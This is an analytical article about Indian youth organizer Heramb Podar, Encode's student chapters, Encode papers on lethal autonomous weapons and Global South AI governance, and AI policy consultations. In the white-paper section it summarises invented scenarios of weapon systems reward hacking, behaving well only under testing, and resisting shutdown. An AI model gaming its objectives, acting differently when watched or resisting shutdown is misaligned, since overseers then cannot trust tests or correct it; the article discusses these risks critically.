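# Heramb Podar's youth organizing on AI governance and field-building in India

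## Heramb Podar, Encode and the Indian setting

Heramb Podar is an AI policy researcher and youth organizer in India. While studying at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Roorkee, a public engineering university, Podar represented the Indian chapter of Encode, a youth-led organization that campaigns for rules on AI. Podar also writes on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two sites that host much of the debate about the risks of advanced AI. Podar's field is AI governance, which covers the laws, standards and public bodies that societies use to try to steer how companies and states build and use AI.

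Part of it is also field-building, which means bringing people into a field and supporting them through groups, courses, mentoring, events and funding. In AI safety, much of the money for this and many of the recruits come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Many people in the movement worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and see AI systems escaping human control as one of its main possible causes. In an undated forum comment, Podar wrote that draft laws and national AI strategies rarely mention existential risk, and that only a very small minority of civil society groups seem concerned about it.

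### Podar's documented roles

Most public information about Podar's positions comes from two short, undated profiles. The one on the EA Forum lists Podar as a student at IIT Roorkee and an AI policy research fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a think tank in Washington. It is the only source for the fellowship. In it, Podar offers to help others get started in AI governance and forecasting, to discuss EA in the Global South, and to explain AI policy outside the US and the EU. Podar asks in return for "dumbed down" technical conversations for policy people, which suggests a focus on policy rather than technical work.

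The other profile, Erevna's *Heramb Podar*, is on a site that Harvard University hosts. It lists Podar as co-executive director of Policy for the People, which Erevna's *Policy for the People* describes in one line as an effort to amplify young people's voices in public policy and civic engagement. The profile also lists an internship on AI standards at the Millennium Project (a futurist think tank), a book on cryptocurrency policy in India, and helping to lead non-profits that assisted more than 65,000 people across India during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody outside Erevna seems to have published a check of the 65,000 figure.

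The link to Encode rests on firmer ground, because Podar's name appears on two of its publications, from October 2024 and January 2025.

### How Encode's chapters worked

Encode began in July 2020, when Sneha Revanur, a fifteen-year-old high school student, organized other students against a California ballot measure that they believed would spread biased algorithms through the state's justice system. Voters rejected the measure that November by a 13% margin, according to Encode Justice, as the organization was then called. The students went on to work on surveillance, disinformation and eventually catastrophic risk.

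That last addition came from a change in Revanur's thinking. She told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization with roots in effective altruism, that in 2020 she feared people would hand decisions to AI systems that weren't good enough to make them. Friends argued that she should worry about much more capable systems, but she was persuaded only after ChatGPT came out in her first year of college and she was using language models every day. Encode's public position came to cover both worries. On its older home page, Encode Justice called the split between present harms and future threats a false choice.

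In 2024, Encode had, by its own count, nearly 1,000 high school and college students in over 50 chapters across more than 40 US states and 30 countries. A chapter was a group of student volunteers working under Encode's name in a state or country or on a campus, and Encode called the chapters autonomous. Encode's *Our Chapters* page, still online in November 2025, listed 1,300 students and the same number of states and countries. Neither count comes with an explanation of who qualifies as a member or a breakdown by country.

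People who wanted to join or start a chapter began on that same page. Its map had a pin for each chapter, with a link to the chapter's volunteer form, and anyone who found no pin for their state or country could start a chapter there. A small team, made up partly of students, coordinated the chapters. Encode Justice's staff biography *Kashyap Rajesh* describes a high school senior in Illinois who oversaw the whole network, directed its public awareness work, and twice a year brought chapter leads together in person to meet technology executives and lawmakers.

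An undated call for international volunteers, from 2025 or later, gives the clearest picture of what Encode expected from people outside the United States. It offered two country-level roles. Organizers had to lead at least one policy report or memo on their country, run a minimum number of education workshops, and help the education lead develop curricula and briefings to fit local conditions. They could also do research, coalition-building or press work. Supporters had to know the local technology policy, answer questions and share contacts, but they did not have to start anything themselves.

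"Chapter" could mean different things. The California chapter held a summit on AI startups at UC Berkeley. The French chapter sent the European Commission recommendations for the Hiroshima Process, the G7's effort to agree on principles for advanced AI. Chapters in North Carolina, Oregon and Georgia joined an alliance that EFF, an American digital rights organization, runs for local groups. EFF interviewed the North Carolina leader about that chapter's membership and projects. A country could also have a pin on the map because one or two people there wrote policy papers.

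### The network in 2026

Encode has since narrowed its focus to US policy. In March 2026 it still had a director of public education, Kashyap Rajesh, and a director of international affairs, Adrian Klaits, whose stated aim was an international community of technically savvy young people working on AI policy. By July both posts had gone from the team page, and everyone listed there worked on US policy, law or operations. In August, Encode's home page described it as "a small advocacy team" fighting to make AI work for the American people. The page listed victories in state legislatures and Congress and did not mention chapters.

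Revanur explained the change in her May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. She found it exciting that Encode could get its unpaid students to call their members of Congress or turn out in a particular state, but said it was "really hard to translate that into genuine political outcomes". She also doubted that the old model had ever entitled anyone to speak for the public, since people's views on AI are so varied and often half-formed. Encode now works with groups that already have a settled position, such as child-safety campaigners and parents whose children died after using AI companions, and lets them speak for themselves. Qureshi, who conducted the interview, describes this as a pivot away from a grassroots network of students.

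It is unclear whether the chapters formally closed or just lost central support. Revanur described the volunteer network as "what we were doing before", and the staff who recruited, trained and coordinated the students no longer appear on the team page. A student in Ghana or India could presumably keep using the name unchallenged for a while.

### What is known about Encode India

On 15 October 2024, Encode posted *The Technical Risks of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a policy brief by Alycia Colijn of Encode Justice Netherlands and Podar of "Encode Justice India". This is the earliest dated mention of the Indian chapter, which may well be older.

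*Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) is a report on how rich countries could bring the Global South into AI governance. It lists Podar, the primary author, and K. Surya Kailash as contributors from Encode India. Podar was the only signatory for India. Podar (2025) announced the report on the EA Forum on 26 January, in a post with the same title, and wrote that it had contributors from eight Global South countries. Klaits and one other contributor came from Encode's American side.

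Only two names and two publications have come to light for Encode's Indian chapter. There is no founding date, event page, or membership or attendance figure, and no sign of a reading group, talk or campus drive. Podar studied at Roorkee, but no source places a chapter on that campus. Encode did not include India among the chapters whose work it highlighted in 2025, and the only in-country event listed among the past actions in its call for volunteers is a conference in Nigeria. This lack of records is weak evidence that the chapter did little else, since student groups often organize by chat message and leave nothing a search would find, but it is not evidence that the chapter did more.

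Revanur's verdict on volunteers doesn't carry over neatly to a chapter whose known output is writing. Her complaint about cost was mainly about American politics, where the point of having many students was to put pressure on elected officials. Two people can write a policy paper, and if it is good, it doesn't matter much that there were only two of them.

Her doubt about representation is harder to dismiss. Podar and colleagues addressed world leaders "as youth representatives and advocates from the Global South", and argued that young people are the largest demographic group in the regions that AI will change most. That may be so, but it doesn't give the signatories a mandate to speak for those young people. No one can say how many young Indians supported the signature for India, so readers have to judge the report's arguments on their merits.

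### India's policy on AI

The Indian government, whose policy an Indian chapter would most naturally want to influence, has so far regulated AI lightly. It has relied on existing laws and voluntary measures, and has been wary of rules that might slow the industry down. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology leads on AI. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the government issued that November, are subtitled "Enabling Safe and Trusted AI Innovation", and the preface presents AI as a "force multiplier" for the national goal of becoming a developed country by 2047. The ministry also has a division that trains officials in digital government, for which Ojha (2026) wrote *AI Governance in India*, a case study that presents the country's approach as good practice.

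In January 2025 the Indian government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute. AI safety institutes are state-backed bodies that test AI systems and advise governments on their risks. Britain and the United States launched the first ones in 2023. Podar and colleagues made their own recommendations in January 2025, the first of which was that rich countries help set up such institutes across the Global South, but nothing suggests that either event led to the other.

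A year later India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series of intergovernmental meetings that began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. *AI Impact Summit 2026*, a notice from the Indian embassy in Manila, gave the dates as 19–20 February and billed the event as the first global AI summit in the Global South. The change of name from "safety" to "impact" contributed to a complaint that India had pushed the dangers of the most advanced systems off the agenda. Singh and Ravindran (2026) address that complaint in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, a podcast for the think tank Carnegie India. Balaraman Ravindran co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, which gives him both first-hand knowledge and a stake in the answer.

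The summit's voluntary pledges give the critics some support. According to the legal news site Mondaq (2026), the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments are to produce anonymized data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of AI systems in different languages and contexts, especially in under-represented languages. Neither deals with loss of control or catastrophic misuse. But whether the summit neglected safety depends a good deal on which people and which risks one considers. A model that behaves safely in English but badly in a language with little training data is a real safety problem in India, and Podar and colleagues had made language and cultural bias one of their five objectives.

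Young people were visibly involved in New Delhi. The ministry ran a challenge for 13- to 21-year-olds to show AI projects for social good. CEMCA's *India GPAI Student Community Launched* (2026) reports that on 16 February a Commonwealth education body opened an Indian student community of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. The student community has no evident connection to Encode. Mondaq reports that the summit's child safety track proposed a Youth Safety Advisory Council for India.

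Podar has been skeptical of bodies like that last one, though in a general EA Forum comment that does not mention this proposal. Podar wrote that recommending a national youth council without a mandate can be "a uniquely bad idea". In Podar's view, policymakers who used to ignore one youth organization, usually an inactive one, will then ignore a council of them, while the one proactive person who pushed for it believes the job is done. This is an unusually negative view from someone who has signed documents as a youth representative, and it offers a standard for judging Podar's own recommendations, which are supposed to change the status quo.

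India's light-touch approach to AI regulation may not last. Shivangi Nadkarni, an executive at the software company Persistent Systems, covers Indian digital policy in a column for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Around April 2026, Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reported new AI governance bodies and tougher labeling rules. By about July, Nadkarni saw officials signaling a possible shift toward AI-specific legislation, and in August wrote that the government had started consulting stakeholders and drafting a dedicated law.

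This is about as good an opening as Indian politics is likely to offer a small volunteer group. Ministries often choose whom to invite to early stakeholder meetings, but a bill may later go out for public consultation, when anyone can submit written comments on the draft. A student with a well-argued submission can then take part on the same terms as a trade association. But by the time the drafting started, Encode no longer listed anyone whose job was to help a chapter in India respond.

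## The papers written by Encode's chapters

Podar is a co-author of two Encode papers, both written in response to diplomatic events. In October 2024, he and Alycia Colijn, of Encode's Dutch chapter, responded to a draft text on autonomous weapons that a UN expert group was discussing. Three months later, eleven authors from nine national chapters, including Podar, addressed a paper to the leaders about to meet at an AI summit in Paris. Such events give volunteers in different countries a deadline and a readership. Colijn and Podar marked their contributions as equal, but the authors did not otherwise explain how they divided the work.

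### The white paper on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. States discuss them mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to agree on elements of an "instrument", a word that left open whether the result would be legally binding. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the Dutch chair led this work through a "rolling text", a draft revised between sessions. The white paper responds to the September 2024 version.

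In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar respond to supporters' claim that these weapons would aim better than people do and so kill fewer soldiers and civilians. They argue that a machine could only do this by sorting what it detects into categories. They examine three types of machine learning (from labeled examples, from unlabeled data, and from feedback on actions) and conclude that all of them depend on some sort of pattern or classification. So they want states to regulate the classifying algorithm rather than the outcomes of the weapon.

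The survey of machine learning doesn't really support this conclusion. A system that learns from feedback learns what to do, which isn't the same as learning what things are, and some older weapons home in on radar signals by fixed rules, with no learning. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the survey, because any weapon that picks its own targets has to tell them from everything else, however its makers built it.

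Colijn and Podar next argue that classifiers fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Engineers usually split a dataset at random, train the system on one part and test it on the other. A good score therefore shows only that the system works on data like its training data. During a war, new uniforms and legal definitions appear, and the surroundings look less and less like the training data. Accuracy falls as a result, which engineers call drift, so a score of 99% on last year's data doesn't guarantee the same accuracy this year. This is the strongest part of the paper because it needs no assumptions about very advanced AI.

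Colijn and Podar add that these systems are black boxes, so operators can't inspect one and see which changes will break it. They use "grokking" loosely, to describe systems adapting in unforeseen ways. Researchers use the word more narrowly, for a network that suddenly starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training data, which happens during training rather than in the field.

The paper next covers problems with goals. Reward hacking is when a system scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted. In the paper's example, a weapon attacks building sites and fireworks because it has to reduce the sound of gunfire. Goal misgeneralization is when a system that behaved well in training pursues a different goal in a new situation. The paper's example is a surveillance drone that should follow enemy movements but starts following aid convoys, though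 this could equally be a classification error. The paper also covers systems that behave well only while being tested, and systems that resist being switched off. If a weapon has either problem, passing a test is weak evidence of how it will behave in the field.

All the scenarios are invented, and the paper has no test results from any actual weapon. It also groups very different risks in one table of nine. Drift affects ordinary image classifiers, while resisting shutdown requires a system that can recognize that someone is about to stop it and plan around that, which a target-recognition program on a drone cannot do. A diplomat who found shutdown resistance far-fetched might have stopped reading before taking drift seriously.

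The argument is weakest in its last step, where Colijn and Podar conclude that "we can't reliably control" these weapons because testing cannot guarantee good behavior. No weapon or soldier comes with that guarantee. A defense ministry would want to know how often the system fails, how badly, and whether people in the same position do better, and the paper has no figures on this. It ends by asking for a global consensus and "adaptive oversight mechanisms", but doesn't propose wording for the rolling text. That seems like a missed chance, since the diplomats were editing the text clause by clause.

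### The UN talks since the white paper

In its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group (the GGE on LAWS) still told states to use testing and realistic simulations to learn what their weapons could do. It added that a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, including through real-time machine learning, and that either operators should be able to deactivate it in time or it should disable itself. The group also told states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. These limits are probably the most practical answer to drift, since the world has less time to change while a weapon operates alone.

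Some of this overlaps with the white paper, but that isn't evidence of influence, since Encode was hardly alone in worrying about self-modifying weapons. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 meeting, the chair mentions a "considerable number" of working papers and suggestions from states and observers.

By July 2026 the draft's testing provisions had become more demanding. It called for tests in realistic and variable environments, and for targeting functions that were adequately predictable and reliable, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as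 tanks and warships. It reasoned that a civilian bus carrying troops might be back in civilian use by the time of the strike. Under both rules, machines would not have to make the hardest classifications, and Colijn and Podar's argument supports these rules better than it supports the vague oversight the two asked for.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria complained at the September meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

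The final report also includes a definition that covers any combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without an operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that, read literally, this could include parts of a network that only feed data to a weapon. States might then have to give those parts the legal review that the law of war requires for new weapons. If Sari is right, a classifier running on a distant server could count as part of the weapon, which is close to the main demand of Colijn and Podar's white paper. Sari doubts that the drafters necessarily meant the definition to be this broad.

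In November the members of the CCW met to decide what to do next. Support for rules was broad, and on 29 October 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. States now have until 2028 to elaborate a possible accord but have not committed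 to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons had big advantages, including for limiting harm in war. That is nearly the claim the white paper was written to rebut. A better paper about classifiers probably would not have changed Russia's position.

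### The report on including the Global South

The January 2025 report had a wider subject and many more authors. Four were from India and the United States, and one each came from Ghana, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Bangladesh, Lebanon, Uzbekistan and Kenya. One person signed for each of the eight Global South chapters, and the Americans did not sign. Podar announced the report on the EA Forum fifteen days before the summit opened on 10 February. That was late for changing the agenda, though the authors also had future summits in mind.

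Podar and colleagues gave rich countries six reasons to include the Global South:

1. Companies could otherwise move risky work to countries with weak rules, as firms did when they shipped toxic waste to poorer countries in the 1980s and 1990s.
2. AI risks cross borders, as contaminated Chinese milk did in 2008. It affected more than 300,000 children, and 24 countries banned the products.
3. Countries are more likely to respect agreements that they helped to make. The authors point to the UN's migration compact, which suffered withdrawals.
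4. The Global South knows about risks that others miss. Mobile money lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of poverty but also brought new kinds of fraud.
5. Common standards benefit everyone, as they do in aviation.
6. It is unfair to leave out 88% of the world's population.

The case rests mostly on these analogies, which aren't equally good. The toxic waste example fits well, since a company in a rich country could test or sell a product abroad that it couldn't sell at home. But the harm in that example falls on the poorer country, which gives rich governments more of a moral reason to act than a selfish one. The milk example is meant to supply the selfish reason, but the country with weak oversight produced the milk, whereas most of the Global South imports its AI. Weak rules in Ghana would mainly hurt Ghanaians and would do little to make a model from California more dangerous in Europe.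 The argument works better for cyberattacks, which people can launch from anywhere.

The migration example nearly undermines the argument it is meant to support. The best-known governments to stay out of that compact were rich ones, including the United States, Australia and Austria. It therefore shows that an agreement can fail because powerful countries dislike it, which is a different problem from poor countries having no say. The poverty figure in the mobile money example comes from a published study, but the paper then says that policymakers in these regions developed "innovative responses" to the new risks, and it doesn't name one.

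The report contains no new data, interviews or surveys. The closest it comes is a figure, based on official participant lists, showing who attended the first two AI summits. Podar and colleagues suggest that absent countries may have had no invitation, too few resources, or no interest in the agenda. They didn't try to find out which, although nine of the eleven authors belonged to Global South chapters and could have asked officials at home why their country had stayed away, or what it had gained by attending. The report gives an example from only one of the eight signatory countries, Kenya. This is a strange way to use a network of national chapters, because the main thing a student in Tashkent or Beirut can add to a policy paper is knowledge of Uzbekistan or Lebanon, and the report includes almost none of that knowledge.

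### The five objectives and what became of them

The authors gave each of their five objectives a timetable:

| Objective | First step | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety institutes in the Global South | Feasibility study begins within six months | Plan and funding proposals within a year, groundwork by two years |
| Global moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons | Technical workshop within four months | Technical report within a year |
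| Responsible use of AI for the UN's development goals | Working group within three months | Draft guidelines within six months, pilot tests at one year |
| Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Task force within three months | Findings on human rights impact assessments within a year |
| Less language and cultural bias in AI | Design of stress tests begins within three months | Results within a year |

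The first objective is the most developed. Podar and colleagues feared that countries without a safety institute would have to accept standards written by others for different conditions. The feasibility study was meant to identify the obstacles and the resources each place needed. A detailed plan with funding proposals would follow, and then the first groundwork.

Meanwhile, the existing institutes in rich countries would have three jobs. They would agree on emergency procedures so that experts could quickly reach a vulnerable country if an AI system failed there. They would work with local institutions on "localised adaptation blueprints", versions of their safety procedures adapted to local languages, risks and regulators. And they would set up lasting partnerships, with joint research and fellowships for researchers and policymakers. The proposal follows the model of the Global Health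 Security Agenda, through which countries help each other prepare for epidemics.

Starting with a study is wiser than demanding an institute in every capital. But the paper did not specify who should commission the study, which countries it should cover or what any of this would cost. A government that liked the idea would have had to work out these details itself, and no particular government was asked to.

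The two years end in early 2027. India announced its own institute in the same month as the report. The closest later development is the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which five organizations launched on 20 February 2026 at the summit in New Delhi. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists the founders as Digital Futures Lab, a center at IIT Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. In the first year, they planned to test AI in many languages, classify gender-related harms, write guidelines for government purchasing, develop better evaluation methods, and study AI in health information systems.

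The network began with research groups in the South, whereas the report had looked to governments in the North. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own institutes soon, and that independent organizations could fill the gap. So the network is partly a substitute for the institutes that Podar and his colleagues wanted. Abhishek Singh of the Indian government's AI mission traced the idea to conversations with Aneja a few months earlier, and nothing in his account suggests that Encode played a part.

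Global South representation had barely changed. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said at the same event that Kenya was the only Global South member of the international network of safety institutes. Kenya was already a member when the network first met in November 2024, before the report came out.

The moratorium on autonomous weapons has fared worse, as the November agreement to hold two more years of talks shows. Podar and colleagues cited the white paper in support of the moratorium, but one of their proposals is hard to reconcile with the white paper's argument. They wanted safety institutes to build AI tools that would detect autonomous weapons in conflict zones. Such a tool would be a classifier used in a changing war, where Colijn and Podar expected classifiers to fail. Autonomous weapons would also be very hard to detect. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but whether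 a drone is choosing its own targets may depend on a software setting.

The objective on language did better. In New Delhi, AI companies promised to work on testing in more languages, and the new network took up the same task. Podar and colleagues' own request was less clear. They described their "stress tests" in one place as a way to find bias in AI models, and in another as a way to probe rich countries' regulations with imagined scenarios from the Global South. The development objective called for safety audits of AI projects by agencies such as USAID, the American aid agency. It lost that intended partner almost at once, when the US government closed USAID in July 2025.

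All these recommendations are for rich countries. In a footnote, Podar and colleagues said an upcoming report would address what governments in the Global South should do. Podar wrote separately about policy in those countries in a 2025 essay.

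## Podar's case for influencing governments outside the US and EU

The Encode report of January 2025 asked rich countries to make room for the Global South. Podar (2025), in *Why Engaging with Global Majority AI Policy Matters*, argued that advocates should also approach governments there directly. ("Global Majority" is another name for the Global South.) Podar posted the essay on the EA Forum on 2 July, after six to eight months of helping to draft AI policy recommendations and official statements. Podar lists the recipients as Chile, Lesotho, Malaysia, Israel (a rich country and an odd fit for the Global Majority), the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (the African Union's human rights body) "and others", which might include India.

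Podar admits that influencing other governments may look less valuable than influencing the US or the EU, but he gives four reasons to do it: national rules can serve as a fallback, few other people are doing the work, these countries could help build a more plural international system, and AI risks differ from place to place. His essay drew no comments on the EA Forum.

### National rules as a fallback

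Podar thinks global agreement on AI is getting harder and wants each country to have safeguards that would hold even if the big frameworks failed. The US had already dropped President Biden's executive order on AI, and Podar asked what would happen if lobbying watered down the EU's AI Act next. Even modest national rules could then reduce misuse in areas such as biometric surveillance, automated welfare decisions and predictive policing.

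The worry about Europe was reasonable. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, reports that the European Commission and Parliament took steps to weaken the AI Act's safeguards after its adoption. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws. The campaign group CDT Europe criticized it for weakening the AI Act and other laws, according to Digital Watch's *EU moves forward on new online child protection rules*. The Act survived, so Podar's worst case has not happened.

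But AI laws outside the US and EU are a weak fallback if they tend to weaken when the EU's do. Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, describes Latin American countries as following the EU model, and Podar says that governments often copy international frameworks or adapt them only lightly. If the EU relaxes its rules, countries still drafting theirs have a reason to do the same. Chile's AI bill was still before its Congress in June 2026, so Chile did not yet have an AI law to fall back on.

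Podar also argues that in many of these countries the state is the most powerful actor, so the decisions of ministries, police departments and public buyers often matter more than those of companies. The essay's examples are Rwanda, where bureaucratic categories helped killers identify their targets in the 1994 genocide, and apartheid South Africa, which collected data to enforce segregation. These examples are good reasons to care about what governments do with data, but they offer less support for written safeguards, since both states wanted the harm and a guidance document would hardly have stopped them.

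India's light-touch guidelines are a milder example of the problem. The news site The Wire points out that they create no enforceable duties, even for high-risk uses by the state in welfare and policing. Both are among the areas where Podar hoped national rules would help.

### From a comment to a changed policy

The essay's main practical proposal is to influence governments by responding to public consultations on draft policies, which doesn't require millions in funding or an office in the capital. Hardly anyone responds to these consultations, and Podar reports that some drew fewer than ten public submissions. Officials often borrow from a UNESCO recommendation or the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and sometimes they misunderstand it. Podar mentions a policy document that wrongly assumed only European countries could join the treaty. Podar argues that one well-argued submission that corrects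 such a mistake or describes an overlooked risk can change how the ministry sees the issue.

Podar gives no example of that last step, a comment changing a text. When a consultation gets few submissions, advocates are neglecting it, but officials may be neglecting it too.

Colombia is a useful test because its consultation was small. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares how Australia, Colombia and the United States asked the public about AI. Colombia's science ministry released a draft roadmap two days before opening the consultation, which ran for just over a week in early 2024 and received 73 responses, more than half from academics. The ministry published the final version six days after the deadline. It told the researchers that it had analyzed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones, but the researchers found that the final version kept the draft's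 structure and content and didn't mark any changes that came from the public.

Australia received 510 submissions, the most of the three, and gave the fullest reply. Its government matched concerns to planned measures, set up a temporary expert group, and responded to suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurers' association and one anonymous individual. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policy in response. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they don't support the idea that each comment has more influence when a government receives fewer. Whether officials have the time and willingness to answer seems to matter more.

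An earlier survey supports Podar's argument better. In *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Zable (2023) looked at 68 countries and the EU and found that 43 had a national AI strategy by October 2022. Thirteen had invited comments from anyone, and only four of those showed how comments had changed the text: Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay. Two of the four are in Latin America, and Chile is on Podar's list. Some of the other nine may have made changes without saying so.

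The best support for trying to influence governments through public consultations comes from a reply on the EA Forum. Podar had written in a quick take that more people in EA should respond to public calls for comment. A commenter agreed, citing submissions from 2016, 2017 and 2022, and suspected that years of such responses had done a lot to make existential risk a normal topic in British policy "before the big moves we've seen in the last year". The "big moves" were probably the AI summit and safety institute of 2023, which would date the exchange to 2023 or 2024. If the commenter is right, consultations can work when researchers whom officials come to know make many submissions over several years, which is different from sending one good comment to a ministry on another continent.

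Civil society in Brazil also seems to have had some success. CIVICUS credits it with countering a weak, self-regulatory approach that companies had lobbied for. The groups that campaigned were based in Brazil and had more to offer than a written comment.

Outsiders may have the best chance of influencing a government when its draft policy contains plain mistakes. South Africa published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April, after it emerged that at least 10% of the academic sources in its reference list were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A government in that position could benefit from a careful outside reader, as could the one that misread the European treaty. Persuading a ministry to restrict its own police is harder than catching such errors.

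### The submissions themselves

Only one of the five bodies Podar names can be matched to a likely document. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), where Podar's profile lists a fellowship, sent comments on the second draft of Lesotho's AI policy on 20 March 2025, within the period Podar describes. CAIDP does not name the drafters on its list of statements, so Podar's part in this one is plausible but unconfirmed.

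The comments may have come late. Earlier that month the responsible minister had spoken of a "newly developed and validated" policy, according to the Government of Lesotho's *Lesotho’s AI Vision Takes Center Stage at Ministerial Round Table* (2025). But the government still had plenty of time for revisions. In August 2026, CADE's *Lesotho moves from AI policy to national strategy and digital infrastructure planning* (2026) described the policy as recently finalized. The policy's priorities include ethical and human rights safeguards, according to a summary by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks AI policy. CAIDP would surely welcome that, but so would UNESCO and nearly everyone else who advises governments on AI, so the wording alone can't show whose advice Lesotho took. Comparing the second draft, the comments and the final text might show it.

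KICTANet's *Call for Input on the Draft Study on Human and Peoples’ Rights* (2025) gives 8 May 2025 as the African Commission's deadline for comments on a draft study of AI and human rights. The timing fits Podar's account, but the only CAIDP statement to the Commission found so far is from April 2021. Other groups' submissions include the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint Input on the ACHPR’s Draft Study on Human and Peoples’ Rights* (2025), which dealt with children, and joint comments from ICNL (2025), a group that works on laws affecting civil society, and four African partners, including the Women of Uganda Network. Podar's submission would have joined those of organized coalitions, some with much better local knowledge.

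No submission by Podar to Chile, Malaysia or Israel has surfaced. Malaysia opened a consultation on its national AI action plan on 1 July 2025, only a day before Podar's post, so the work described in the post was probably on something else. The consultation would have been a poor fit for the route anyway, since MLex's *Malaysia seeks public input for national AI action plan* (2025) describes a short questionnaire about the public's hopes and concerns. A better chance came on 10 July 2026, when Malaysia's National AI Office published a detailed paper on a planned AI law and asked for comments, as Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) explains.

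CAIDP also wrote to India's IT ministry about AI governance on 28 February 2025, the day after the ministry's consultation on its guidelines closed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *India* (2025). India isn't a neglected case in Podar's sense, at least when the government advertises a consultation widely. MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025), the page where the government asked in June for ideas for its AI summit, shows 645 submissions. That is nearly twice the 326 that the United States received in the consultation Aaronson and Moreno studied. The number of comments is a rough guide to neglect, and poor countries don't always receive fewer than rich ones.

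CAIDP's *Public Voice* sensibly says that government agencies need not agree with the comments they receive but should give a "reasoned response". Advocates who asked for one and published it next to their submission would also give others a way to tell whether submitting comments works.

### Which governments matter most

One objection to Podar's priorities is that the companies building the most capable AI systems are mostly in the United States and China. Lesotho's government can decide how its police use face recognition, but it can't inspect a lab in San Francisco or delay a model's release.

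Podar accepts part of this. In an undated quick take, he called the Biden administration's controls on chip exports a step in the right direction and said they had improved his view of computing power as a means of governing AI, a lever the US government holds. He added that US policymakers were using it to hold back China's technology rather than to pause AI, and that this difference in aims would probably eventually divide them from AI safety advocates.

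Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, argues in *AI policy formation must include voices from the global South* that concentrating on China, the US and Europe would miss chances to address risks particular to the Global South. Her argument is good for risks like police surveillance but poor for the risk of losing control of a frontier model. Podar's essay presents work with governments outside the US and EU as potentially pivotal for global AI safety, but its examples are mostly about misuse by states, systems that work badly outside the West, and weapons. Podar makes a decent case for working on those harms in the countries where they occur, but says very little about how a better policy in Lesotho or Chile would reduce existential risk.

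The link is supposed to be diplomacy. Podar points out that countries such as Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia have brought others together before, in the Non-Aligned Movement, BRICS and the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms. They could become trusted mediators between North and South. However, Podar does not report addressing any of these three governments. The Cartagena Protocol is also an imperfect precedent for AI. The United States, the largest grower of genetically modified crops, never joined, but the treaty is still useful because a country can refuse a shipment of seed at the port. It is much harder to keep out a model that people reach over the internet.

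Podar's point about local risks is sound. Models trained mostly on Western data can fail elsewhere, and the EU's rules depend on auditors and civil liberties that some countries lack. But this point is hard to reconcile with trying to influence governments through consultations, because if the risks in Lagos or Kuala Lumpur are so different from those in Brussels, a fellow at a Washington think tank is not the best person to describe them.

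The essay's longest example of a local risk is autonomous weapons. Podar says over 80% of conflicts in the past decade took place in the Global South, and he expects armies to use these weapons mostly there. That may happen, though Ukraine has been the main testing ground for new drones since 2022. A national AI policy would do little about the use of these weapons in either the Global South or Ukraine.

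### Advice to advocates

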